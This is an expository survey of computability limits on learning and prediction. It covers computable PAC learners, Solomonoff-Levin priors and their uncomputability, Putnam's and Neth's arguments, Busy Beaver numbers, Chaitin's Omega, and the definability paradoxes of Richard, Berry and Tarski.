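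Suppose we describe classes by programs that list the codes of their hypotheses. Sterkenburg uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide which of these classes are learnable, unless all of them are or none are. Having a finite VC dimension is a Σ₂ property, since it means that *there is* a number d such that *for all* sets of d steps, some pattern on those steps is missing from all the hypotheses in the class. Learnability with a computable sample size is a stronger condition, and it is Σ₃. For some families of classes, these problems are as hard as their levels allow.

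Sterkenburg also shows that if the usual axioms of set theory prove no false statements of arithmetic, then there are infinitely many classes whose learnability they can neither prove nor disprove. If the axioms settled all but finitely many cases, a program could decide learnability by searching for proofs, but no program can. So the kind of independence that Ben-David and colleagues found remains even when learners must be programs.

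### Do the counterexamples matter?

All the classes here that no computable learner can learn, or that only an improper one can, refer to programs or proofs by number. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor point out that such numberings are arbitrary. Which formula of arithmetic is the fifth depends on the numbering chosen, and so do the hypotheses in these classes. The hypotheses people usually want to learn, such as half-planes, do not depend on a numbering.

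Akbari and Harrison-Trainor make the idea of a natural class precise by giving every program in a theorem access to the same oracle. A statement about natural objects should have the same truth value whichever oracle is chosen. The truth of an artificial statement may vary with the oracle, but Donald Martin proved that, for all reasonably definable statements, it stops varying once the oracle is powerful enough. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor therefore count a result as true of natural classes if it holds for all sufficiently powerful oracles.

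By this standard, every natural PAC learnable class has a proper computable learner if it has a c.e. representation or is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its hypotheses. For natural PAC learnable classes that meet neither condition, the paper proves only that an improper computable learner exists, and the proof assumes the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice. The paper interprets this result to mean that only strong set-theoretic assumptions could produce a natural class without such a learner.

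Some natural classes of computable hypotheses are PAC learnable but have no proper computable learner. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor construct such classes as countable unions of closed classes, though they doubt that anyone would want to learn them in practice. Their positive results don't limit the learner's running time, so a natural class may have a computable learner that is far too slow to use.

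## Weighing hypotheses and predicting from them

An agent can give each of its hypotheses a weight and predict with the weighted average, instead of settling on one hypothesis and ignoring the others that fit its data. The average can include hypotheses that give only probabilities, and its extra loss compared with any one hypothesis has a bound that holds on every data stream. But if the hypotheses cover every computable pattern, no program can compute the average.

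### Probabilities for records

A record of the lamp is a string such as 101, where 1 means "on" and 0 means "off". A probability measure μ assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the lamp's record begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), because one of the two states must come next. If a fair coin sets the lamp at each step, every string of length n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Hypothesis A, under which the lamp is on at the even steps, is also a measure. It gives probability 1 to the strings 1, 10, 101 and so on, and 0 to strings that depart from this pattern.

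A measure μ is computable if some program, given any x and n, outputs a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of μ(x). After the record x, the probability under μ that the lamp will be on next is μ(x1)/μ(x). A program can compute this ratio for any computable measure, as long as μ(x) is not zero.

Suppose an agent has a list of measures μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … with positive weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. Their mixture is the measure ξ(x) = w₀μ₀(x) + w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + … If the agent predicts from the mixture, it in effect multiplies each weight, after each step, by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

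For example, let the agent give weight 1/4 to hypothesis A, 1/4 to "always on" and 1/2 to the fair coin. If the lamp in fact follows A, the first four steps go like this:

| Step | State | Probability the mixture gave it | Log loss in bits | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | off | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 2 | on | 5/6 | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| 3 | off | 9/10 | 0.15 | 1.83 |

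The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. Step 1 rules out the hypothesis "always on" and raises the weight of A to 2/3. The total loss keeps growing after step 3, but it never exceeds 2 bits.

### The most a mixture can lose

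The limit of 2 bits comes from A's initial weight of 1/4. The general argument takes three steps:

1. The probabilities that ξ gives to the successive states of a record x multiply together to ξ(x). The losses are minus the logarithms of these probabilities, so the total loss is −log₂ ξ(x).
2. The mixture is a sum that includes wᵢμᵢ(x), so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x).
3. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss is at most −log₂ wᵢ more than the total loss of μᵢ.

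A hypothesis with weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, can therefore do better than the mixture by at most 20 bits over the whole infinite sequence. This holds whatever the lamp does, even if every hypothesis in the mixture is false.

If the lamp follows a hypothesis of this weight that fixes its state at every step, that hypothesis has no loss, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. The mixture therefore assigns the actual state a probability of 1/2 or less at no more than 20 steps, and 0.9 or less at no more than 131. Its probability for the actual state therefore approaches 1.

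If the true hypothesis gives only probabilities, the mixture's predictions approach the true ones with probability one. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, bound how often the two can differ. They measure the distance between the predictions at each step by adding up, over all states, the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The expected number of steps at which this distance is at least ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin controls the lamp, and the hypothesis that it does has weight 2⁻²⁰ in the mixture. A prediction of 0.6 is about 0.0101 from the true 0.5 by this measure. On average, the mixture's prediction is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more at fewer than 1,400 steps of the endless sequence.

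There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many computable measures. Giving each measure a positive weight defines a mixture that does as well as any of them, up to a constant number of bits. Sterkenburg distinguishes two reasons for calling such a mixture universal. It is reliable, in that its predictions approach the true probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data. It is also optimal, in that it predicts every sequence almost as well as any computable predictor does. Optimality requires only that the competing predictors be computable, not that nature is. But optimality is an odd standard if an agent couldn't use the mixture, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can compute it.

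### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. He argued that an inductive method should eventually detect any computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable. He then proved that no method can satisfy both conditions.

Let p be any computable predictor, which gives a probability for "on" after each finite record. We build a sequence that p fails to predict:

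1. At each step, compute p's probability for "on", given the record so far, to within 0.05.
2. If the computed value is 1/2 or more, turn the lamp off. Otherwise, turn it on.

The approximation is necessary because no program can always determine whether a computable number is exactly 1/2. Since p never assigns the actual state a probability above 0.55, it loses at least 0.86 bits per step, or more than 860 bits over the first thousand. Yet the two instructions are a program for the sequence, so the sequence is computable, and a predictor that used this program would lose nothing.

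The mixture of all computable measures loses only a constant number of bits on any computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. It follows that no program can list exactly the computable measures. If a program could, we could give the measures on its list the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and compute the mixture to within 1/2ⁿ by adding up the first few terms accurately, since the later ones contribute almost nothing. The mixture would then be a computable predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence, which is impossible. The same obstacle prevents a program from listing the total computable functions, and we can get around it in a similar way, by allowing descriptions that sometimes give no answer.

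### Machines that stall

A monotone machine reads a series of fair coin tosses and prints digits that it can never erase. For any given string x, the probability that the machine's output begins with x depends only on the machine.

In a small example, the machine prints 1 and reads one toss. If the toss is tails, it prints 1 forever. If the toss is heads, it runs program 4 and, if that program halts, prints 0 forever. Program 4 halts after a million steps, so the strings 10 and 11 each have probability 1/2, and these probabilities add up to the full probability of the string 1.

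If program 1, which never halts, replaces program 4, the string 1 still has probability 1 and 11 still has probability 1/2, but 10 now has probability 0. Half of the probability is lost because the machine prints nothing more after heads. The result is a semimeasure, which assigns the empty string a probability of at most 1 and every string x a probability at least as large as the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1.

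A program can approximate these probabilities from below. It runs the machine on all finite series of tosses, alternating among them. Whenever it finds a series of k tosses that makes the machine print x, it adds 1/2ᵏ to the total for x, unless a shorter beginning of the same series already makes the machine print x. The totals never fall, so the semimeasure is lower semicomputable. In the example, the total for the string 10 stays at zero for the first million steps of program 4 and then jumps to 1/2. With program 1 it stays at zero forever, and there is no general method for telling whether a total that is still zero will rise.

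The semimeasures that monotone machines define in this way are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. A program can list all the machines because it only has to check that their rules are well formed, not find out which machines stall. So it can also list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include all the computable measures.

### The Solomonoff-Levin prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed several methods of universal prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave them a rigorous form around 1970. Let ν₀, ν₁, ν₂ and so on be the semimeasures on the list, and define

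M(x) = ½ν₀(x) + ¼ν₁(x) + ⅛ν₂(x) + …

This is a Solomonoff-Levin prior. There are infinitely many of them, since one can list the machines in another order or choose other weights.

The prior M belongs to the class it averages over. It is a semimeasure, because a weighted sum of semimeasures still satisfies the two inequalities. It is also lower semicomputable, because at stage s a program can add up the first s terms, using the stage-s approximation to each semimeasure. These sums never decrease as s increases, and they converge to M(x). So M is on the list as νₖ for some k, and one term of the sum that defines M is a multiple of M.

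The bound on loss follows from the inequality M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) alone, so it holds here too. M's loss exceeds that of any lower semicomputable semimeasure, including any computable measure, by at most a constant number of bits. M therefore eventually predicts every computable sequence.

Putnam's construction does not turn M into a program for a sequence that M fails to predict. Each step requires a state whose probability is not much more than 1/2. A program that approximates M(x1) and M(x) from below isn't guaranteed to find one, because either value may still rise.

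M can be defined equivalently with a universal machine, which uses its first few tosses to choose a machine from the list and passes the remaining tosses to that machine. If i tails followed by heads select machine i, that machine is chosen with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, so the universal machine's output begins with x with probability M(x). Each series of k tosses that leads to x contributes 1/2ᵏ, so shorter programs contribute more. If a program of 20 digits makes the universal machine print the lamp's whole sequence, M loses at most 20 bits on it.

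Many writers see this as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains why these priors are reliable. One can define the same priors using biased coins, and then a program's length no longer determines its contribution. The priors are reliable because each is at least a constant multiple of every semimeasure in the class, however one defines the priors.

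### Predictions are only limit-computable

M's prediction of "on" after the record x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Both numbers are lower semicomputable, so the ratio is limit-computable, but its approximation can rise or fall. Suppose the current approximations are 0.10 for M(x1) and 0.20 for M(x), so the prediction is 0.5. If the approximation to M(x) then rises to 0.25, the prediction falls to 0.4. If the approximation to M(x1) later rises to 0.20, the prediction rises to 0.8.

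Leike and Hutter proved that one cannot improve on this by finding a cleverer way to approximate the ratio from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We could then use it to build a sequence as follows:

1. Consider records in which the lamp is on for 1, 2, 3 or more steps, and approximate M's prediction of "on" after each of them, working on all the records in turns.
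2. Stop when one of these approximations exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because "always on" is a computable sequence and M eventually predicts it.
3. Keep the lamp on for that many steps, and then turn it off for one step.
4. Repeat the procedure from there. The search always ends, because any finite record followed by "always on" is also a computable sequence.

The resulting sequence is computable, and the lamp is off infinitely often. Each time it is off, M gave "on" a probability above 1/2, so it gave "off" less than 1/2 and lost more than one bit. Its total loss is infinite, which contradicts the constant limit on its loss for computable sequences.

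Another defect of M is that its predictions for "on" and "off" may add up to less than 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that an agent whose probabilities break the usual axioms can accept a series of bets on which it is sure to lose overall. Solomonoff's remedy, normalisation, rescales the two predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. This never lowers the probability of any string, so the bound on loss still holds. But the normalised probabilities of strings are only limit-computable.

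A measure that isn't computable can't be lower semicomputable either. The probabilities of all strings of length n add up to 1. If we could approximate each one from below, the lower bounds for every string except x would give an upper bound on the probability of x, so we could compute that probability to any precision.

Another remedy is to remove the contribution of every run in which a machine prints only finitely many digits. Identifying these runs is harder than approximating M, and Leike and Hutter showed that for some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

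| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| M, normalised | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| M without the runs that stall | Π₂ | limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| The same, rescaled to a measure | limit-computable with a halting oracle | limit-computable with a halting oracle |

### Which classes have a universal member

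Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, asked how special this class of semimeasures is. One semimeasure dominates another if it is at least some fixed positive multiple of the other on every string. This property limits the extra loss. Hutter took seven classes of measures and semimeasures, defined by how well a program can compute or approximate them, and determined for all 49 ordered pairs whether the first class contains a member that dominates every member of the second. The table combines classes that give the same answers.

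| Can it dominate… | every computable measure? | every lower semicomputable semimeasure? | every limit-computable measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a computable measure or semimeasure | no | no | no |
| a lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes | yes | no |
| a limit-computable measure or semimeasure | yes | yes | no |

The first row strengthens Putnam's result, since it also excludes computable semimeasures. The last column follows from the same diagonal argument with a halting oracle. Given a limit-computable predictor, the oracle lets us choose, at each step, a state to which the predictor assigns probability at most slightly more than 1/2. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, and the predictor fails on it. Sterkenburg notes that stronger oracles do not help, because the same arguments apply at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

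Hutter concludes that the lower semicomputable semimeasures have a special role because, among the seven classes, theirs is the largest that anything limit-computable can dominate. Larger classes exist outside the seven, including one found by Jürgen Schmidhuber that also contains its own universal member, but Hutter notes that there is no largest class of this kind. He adds that what matters for prediction is whether a program can compute or approximate the mixture, and that it has no value in itself that the mixture belongs to the class it is built from.

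### A mixture of computable measures alone

Sterkenburg doubts that lower semicomputability is a natural limit on methods of prediction. This condition applies to the probabilities of whole strings, but a method consists of predictions, and M's predictions do not satisfy it. The class also includes semimeasures only because it would otherwise have no universal member. Some writers interpret a semimeasure's missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg replies that an agent who takes this possibility seriously could represent it in the data, for example with a special pattern of digits.

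If a universal predictor doesn't have to be computable, the mixture of all computable measures looks like a simpler choice. It is a proper measure and assumes only that some computable process generates the data. Defenders of M could once answer that M's predictions are at least limit-computable. Hutter and Muchnik state in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* that their mixture of computable measures is "not even approximable", meaning not limit-computable.

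The way they choose the weights explains why. They list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, fix a weight for each position on the list, and keep only the terms that are measures. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the sum of the remaining weights determines which positions hold measures. Deciding whether a machine defines a measure is at least as hard as deciding whether a program is total, because a machine that prints a 0 each time a given program halts on the next input defines a measure exactly when that program is total. Even a halting oracle can't decide totality for every program, so the sum is not limit-computable.

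A different choice of weights avoids the problem. The construction dates from 2026 and has no peer review behind it, but the proof is short enough to check. The idea is to turn every program into a computable measure, whether or not it was one to begin with:

1. Treat program i as a supposed description of a measure. Make a single list of all requests of the form "give the probability of x to within 1/2ⁿ".
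2. At stage t, run program i on these requests in order, for t steps in all. Accept its answers until it runs out of time or gives an answer that no measure could satisfy together with the earlier ones. (Checking this only involves a finite system of linear inequalities.)
3. By some fixed rule, choose a computable measure that fits the accepted answers. For example, take the first solution in a list of all possible solutions in fractions, and treat any later steps as fair coin tosses.

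If program i describes a measure, it eventually answers every request, and the chosen measures converge to the one it describes. Otherwise, the set of accepted answers stops growing at some stage, and the choice stays fixed after that. Either way, the limit is a computable measure, and every computable measure is the limit for some program. Giving program i the weight 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ therefore produces a mixture of exactly the computable measures, and a program can approximate this mixture by mixing the measures chosen at stage t and letting t increase.

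This is consistent with what Hutter and Muchnik say about their mixture. In the new construction, a program that fails to describe a measure still contributes one, so the weights always add up to 1 and can't be used to tell which programs failed. Hutter's survey already implied that some limit-computable measure dominates every computable one, since the normalised version of M does. The new construction shows that an average of computable measures, with no semimeasures, is enough to do this. Its predictions are limit-computable, like M's.

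M still has two advantages over the new mixture. It loses only a constant number of bits against any lower semicomputable semimeasure, while the general bound for the new mixture covers only computable measures. A program can also approximate M(x) from below, and so compute at every stage an upper bound on M's total loss over the record x. The approximation to the new mixture may rise or fall, so it provides no such bound.

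Hutter and Muchnik, however, found an advantage for mixtures of computable measures. M's predictions are guaranteed to approach the true ones except on a set of sequences with total probability zero. A sequence is random for a measure μ, meaning that it has no detectable irregularity, if M never exceeds μ by more than a constant factor along it. This is equivalent to a standard definition by Per Martin-Löf. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a Solomonoff-Levin prior whose predictions fail to converge to the true ones on some random sequence, while the predictions of their mixture of computable measures converge on all random sequences. They left open whether every Solomonoff-Levin prior fails on some random sequence.

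### Neth's dilemma

No agent can compute M's predictions exactly, so to use them, an agent has to stop approximating at some point and act on the current value. Sterkenburg argues that this undermines the appeal to limit-computability. If the agent follows a computable rule for when to stop, it is using a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence on which that predictor fails. If the rule is not computable, no program can carry out the method. The same objection applies to the new mixture.

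Neth develops a related problem from two replies that defenders of Solomonoff's approach often give. The first concerns the choice of universal machine. After a long run of "off", a prior based on one machine may predict another "off", while a prior based on a stranger machine, which has a very short program for "off until now and on from now", may predict "on". Defenders reply that the disagreement is temporary. Any two Solomonoff-Levin priors dominate each other, and by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their normalised predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. The second reply concerns uncomputability. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard", which practical methods approximate.

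Neth argues that these replies do not work together. An agent that uses an approximation has a computable measure as its prior, and by Putnam's argument every such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that their predictions will ever agree.

For example, suppose one agent treats the lamp as a fair coin, while another gives weight 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to "always off". If the lamp is always off, the first agent predicts "off" with probability 1/2 forever, while the second gives "off" a probability that exceeds 0.999 after ten steps and approaches 1. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal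 disagreement.

If we accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, all of them will rule out some computable sequence in advance, even though a universal prior is meant to avoid ruling out any.

Neth considers the reply that an agent's real prior is M, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting M's probabilities. He grants that this reply would escape the dilemma if an agent could adopt an uncomputable prior, but he thinks it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. His argument counts against the claim that Solomonoff's theory removes subjectivity from the choice of prior. He notes that it creates no new difficulty for Bayesians who already regard that choice as partly subjective.

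A defender can give up that claim and still use the bound on loss. In a notation where no program is the beginning of another, weights of 1/2ᵏ for programs of length k add up to at most 1. An agent can use these weights to mix the predictions of all programs of up to 100 digits, replacing a program's predictions with those of a fair coin from the first step at which it exceeds some time limit. This mixture is computable, and on every possible sequence it loses at most 100 bits more than any of these programs that stays within the time limit. Raising the limits on length and time brings in more programs without weakening the bound for those already included, provided they keep their weights. The ideal prior then describes what this process approaches, though no stage of it is universal.

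Sterkenburg thinks that this leaves little practical guidance. For any computable method of prediction, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make the method count as an approximation to a Solomonoff-Levin prior, so the advice to approximate one excludes nothing. If the advice is only to include as many hypotheses as possible, one hardly needs the theory to give it. Sterkenburg finds it more useful to ask which assumptions a particular method makes and when they are appropriate. The bound supports part of this criticism, because it doesn't show which programs of 100 digits or fewer are worth having, and that depends on the notation.

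## Defining an uncomputable object in finitely many symbols

One line of algebra defines the Solomonoff-Levin prior M, although no program can compute it. An uncomputable function can still have a finite definition. For example, no program can decide membership in the halting set, but the phrase "the set of all n such that program n halts" defines it exactly, and a short program can list its members.

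In 1936, Turing gave an example of a definable number that no machine can compute. One must define an uncomputable function to offer it as an example, so Tibor Radó thought, in *On Non-Computable Functions* (1962), that the search for examples revealed a general belief in a much wider class of well-defined functions than the computable ones, though he added that the extent of this class was vague.

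### From programs to set theory

The table orders six ways to define a set of numbers, from the most demanding to the most permissive.

| The definition is… | Example | What a reader can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| a program that computes the set | the even numbers | the right answer for any number |
| a program that lists the set | the programs that halt | confirmation of any member |
| a program that lists the complement | the programs that never halt | confirmation of any non-member |
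| a program whose guesses converge to the set | 2n for each program n that halts, and 2n + 1 for each that doesn't | guesses that are eventually right, with no sign of when |
| a formula of arithmetic | the total programs | whatever the reader can prove about particular numbers |
| a formula of set theory | the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic | the same, using the axioms of set theory |

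Each way covers every set that the ways above it cover, except that listing a set and listing its complement each cover some sets that the other does not. A reader can prove from the formula for the total programs that the program for dividing by two is total, but no program can make guesses about totality that eventually settle on the truth for every n.

The table ranks definitions, and a set that is easy to compute may have a difficult definition. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Consider the set that contains every natural number if the hypothesis is true and none if it is false. Like the function built from Goldbach's conjecture, this set is computable if the hypothesis is either true or false. But if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the hypothesis,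 so a reader who relies on them cannot work out whether 7 is in the set.

### The Busy Beaver function

Radó's own example measures how long small machines can run before they halt. It uses Turing machines with n states and a tape of 0s and 1s. For each combination of a state and a symbol, a machine either halts or writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters some state. There are 2n such combinations and 4n + 1 options for each, so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines with n states, or 6,561 for n = 2. BB(n), the nth Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes among those that halt when started on a tape of 0s.

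Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, shows the run of a two-state machine with states A and B:

| Step | State | Symbol read | What the machine does | 1s on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right, enters B | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left, enters A | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | keeps the 1, moves left, enters B | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left, enters A | 3 |
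| 5 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right, enters B | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halts | 4 |

No two-state machine runs longer and still halts, so BB(2) = 6. (According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Busy Beaver Frontier*, a 2024 proof established that BB(5) is 47,176,870.)

Radó stressed that the definition assumes only that a non-empty finite set of numbers has a largest member. Aaronson points out that it also assumes each machine either halts or does not.

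With this definition, a reader can run all the n-state machines in parallel and record the longest run that has ended so far. This number never falls and eventually reaches BB(n). The reader can also refute any false claim that BB(n) = k, by checking that no n-state machine halts after exactly k steps or by running the machines until one halts later. No program can confirm every true claim of this kind, because such a program could be used to compute BB.

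No program can compute the busy beaver function BB, because even a computable upper bound on BB would solve the halting problem. One could run any n-state machine for the number of steps the bound gives for n, and if it were still running, it would never halt.

This argument shows that BB exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Aaronson also gives a proof that from some point on, BB exceeds any given computable function f at *every* n. For each n, build a machine that does the following:

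1. It writes n on the tape in binary, using one state for each digit.
2. It computes f(n).
3. It counts down from f(n) to zero, which takes more than f(n) steps, and halts.

The number of states needed to compute f(n) and count down from it doesn't depend on n. Suppose it is 200. A million has 20 binary digits, so a machine with 220 states can run for more than f(1,000,000) steps and then halt. BB(220) is therefore greater than f(1,000,000), and so is BB(1,000,000), because extra states never lower the maximum. Here BB(n) > f(n) for every n from 208 onwards, since 200 plus the number of binary digits in n is then at most n. A faster-growing f may need more than 200 states, but that number is still fixed, and the number of digits grows so slowly that n eventually exceeds the total number of states.

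BB is uncomputable because it eventually exceeds every computable function. Radó pointed out that his proof, unlike the usual ones, does not go through a list of all computable functions and change the nth value of the nth one. Access to BB would let a program solve the halting problem, but not every function that grows this fast would. Aaronson constructs one that would not, though he notes that nobody has found a natural example.

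One can also easily strengthen the definition by giving the machines a halting oracle and again taking the longest run that ends. The resulting function outgrows every function that a program with a halting oracle can compute. One can then give the machines an oracle for this new function, and so on. *More on Higher Order Busy Beaver Functions* (2025) proves that each function in such a series eventually exceeds every computable function of the one before it. All of these functions can be defined in arithmetic, and Aaronson describes how to continue the series beyond every finite stage.

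Aaronson is less willing to follow the philosopher Agustín Rayo, who used second-order logic to define numbers that grow faster still. He does not accept a sequence of integers as well defined if its values might depend on the continuum hypothesis or the axiom of choice. He does think BB(1000) has a definite value. People accept as a fact that BB(2) is 6, he argues, and anyone who doubts that BB(1000) has a value should say at which n the values stop being definite. A sceptic could answer that people accept BB(2) because someone has calculated it, and that this reason stops applying well before n = 1000.

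### Chaitin's number

Someone who knew which n-state machine runs longest before halting could solve the halting problem for all n-state machines. They would run all the machines until that one halted, and any still running would never halt. Knowing how many of the machines halt would also be enough. Among programs 0 to 5 in the earlier example, exactly four halt. Someone who knew only this total could run all six side by side until four had halted, which happens when program 4 stops after a million steps. They could then conclude that programs 1 and 5 never halt. Gregory Chaitin explains in *The Halting Probability Omega* that the answers for N programs therefore contain only about log₂ N bits of information. For a million programs, 20 bits are enough to work out all the answers.

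Chaitin's number, written Ω, encodes such totals for programs of every length in the digits of one real number. Its programs are self-delimiting, meaning that the machine itself determines when it has read the last bit, so no program is the beginning of another. If fair coin tosses supply the bits, the machine reads a particular program of k bits with probability 1/2ᵏ. Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all halting programs, so it is the probability that an endless series of tosses begins with a halting program. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, objects to the looser description of Ω as the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, because the weights 1/2ᵏ of all the programs may add up to less than 1, in which case they are not a probability distribution over programs.

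*Quantumness, Randomness and Computability* (2015) gives a small example with the programs 1, 00 and 010. If all three halt, they contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, or 0.111 in binary. Now suppose that 00 never halts, and add two programs of four bits:

| Program | Halts after | Contribution to Ω | Running total in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 steps | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 010 | 5 steps | 1/8 | 0.101 |
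| 0110 | 1,000 steps | 1/16 | 0.1011 |
| 00 | never | 0 | 0.1011 |
| 0111 | never | 0 | 0.1011 |

For this toy machine Ω is 11/16, or 0.1011. Suppose someone knows only the first two digits, 10, and runs all five programs side by side. After three steps the total is 1/2. If 00 ever halted, it would add 1/4, and Ω would be at least 3/4, so its digits would begin with 11. Program 00 therefore never halts. Someone who knows all four digits can wait until the total reaches 0.1011, which happens after 1,000 steps, and conclude in the same way that 0111 never halts.

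A toy machine with five programs poses no real halting problem, but the method also works for a universal machine with infinitely many programs. Given the first n digits of Ω:

1. Run all programs in turns, and add 1/2ᵏ to the total whenever a program of k bits halts.
2. Stop when the total reaches the number that the n digits express. This always happens, because the total converges to Ω, which is larger than that number.
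3. Conclude that any program of up to n bits that has not halted yet never will. It would add at least 1/2ⁿ, which would take the total above Ω.

The drawback is that the wait in step 2 grows faster than any computable function of n, as Chaitin notes in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*.

*Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* explains that the converse fails, because knowing which programs of up to n bits halt need not settle the first n digits of Ω. In the toy example, a person who knew only whether programs 1 and 00 halt could say only that Ω lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The three longer programs would add 1/4 if they all halted, and the second digit would then be 1 instead of 0.

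Although the definition of Ω is short, no short program can print many of its digits and halt. Given the first n digits, a program could work out which programs of up to n bits halt, run those, and print the smallest number that none of them prints. Suppose a program much shorter than n bits could produce the n digits. Adding these instructions would lengthen it by a fixed amount, so for large n the result would still have fewer than n bits. But it would print a number that no program of up to n bits prints, which is a contradiction.

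### Programs that never finish

This result counts only programs that never take back a digit. A fixed program can approximate Ω from below forever, and each digit of its running total eventually stops changing. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber proposed counting such a program as a description. He called an object describable if some finite program, which may never halt, writes it as a string of bits and changes each bit only finitely many times. The program must write nothing else, so a program that prints the beginnings of all real numbers one after another does not describe any of them.

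The describable strings are the limit-computable ones. Schmidhuber mainly wanted to know which histories of the universe are describable. One of his examples is a universe whose apparently random events follow the halting set, as the lamp does under hypothesis B. This history is describable, but in general no program can print it without sometimes correcting what it has already printed.

Schmidhuber compares three kinds of machine. Monotone machines can never change output they have already written. Enumerable output machines may change their output only to a string that comes later in alphabetical order, so a number they write can only grow. General machines may change their output in any way. To describe the first million digits of Ω, a monotone machine needs a program of about a million bits. An enumerable output machine needs only the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and a program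 of fixed length that keeps updating the digits. Schmidhuber also constructs strings that have short programs on general machines but not on enumerable output machines. Whether an object counts as simple or patternless may therefore depend on how freely the machine can change its output.

This freedom makes it harder to recognise a description. Schmidhuber proves that no program can decide, even in the limit, whether the output of a given program settles. If a program U produced guesses about this that were always right in the end, we could write a program T that takes a number x and reads U's latest guess about program x running on input x. While the guess is "settles", T keeps switching its output between 0 and 1. While the guess is "never settles", T keeps its output at 1. When T runs on its own number, its output switches forever if U's final guess is "settles" and settles at 1 if that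 guess is "never settles", so U is wrong in both cases.

The proposal also excludes some objects that have short definitions, such as the set of total programs. Schmidhuber accepts this because he wants a description to be something a machine can carry out, even if the machine never finishes. A formula may be enough for someone who only wants to pick out an object and reason about it.

### Richard, Berry and Tarski

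Counting every clear phrase as a definition leads to contradictions, such as the one Jules Richard published in 1905. Suppose all the English phrases that define a real number between 0 and 1 are listed from shortest to longest, with phrases of the same length in alphabetical order. The phrase "the number whose nth digit is 2 if the nth digit of the nth number on the list is 1, and 1 otherwise" seems to define a number that differs from every number on the list. But it is itself an English phrase, so the number it defines ought to be on the list.

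Replacing English with the language of arithmetic removes the contradiction and leaves an ordinary diagonal argument. Number the formulas with one free variable, and let D be the set of all n such that formula n is false of the number n. No formula of arithmetic defines D, but one English sentence does, so that sentence must use a notion that arithmetic cannot express.

That notion is truth, as Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s. Suppose that some formula of arithmetic were satisfied by exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Arithmetic can express every mechanical operation on code numbers, including putting the number n into formula n. So "the result of putting n into formula n is not true" could be written as a formula of arithmetic, and it would define D. Since no formula defines D, no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Nor does any formula define the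 relation "formula m is true of n" for all m and n, since that would also let arithmetic define D.

A richer language can fill this gap. Only one way of labelling every sentence of arithmetic "true" or "false" labels the simple equations correctly, labels "not P" true exactly when it labels P false, and follows similar rules for the other logical words and the quantifiers. Set theory can refer to infinite objects such as this labelling, so it can define the true sentences of arithmetic as those labelled "true". But Tarski's argument also applies to set theory, so no formula of set theory defines truth in set theory. The same holds for any language that can express arithmetic and has ordinary true-or-false sentences.

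Another paradox, which Bertrand Russell credited to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry, concerns the phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under a hundred letters defines". Only finitely many phrases are that short, so they leave some numbers undefined, and one of these is the smallest. But the quoted phrase has 58 letters and seems to define it.

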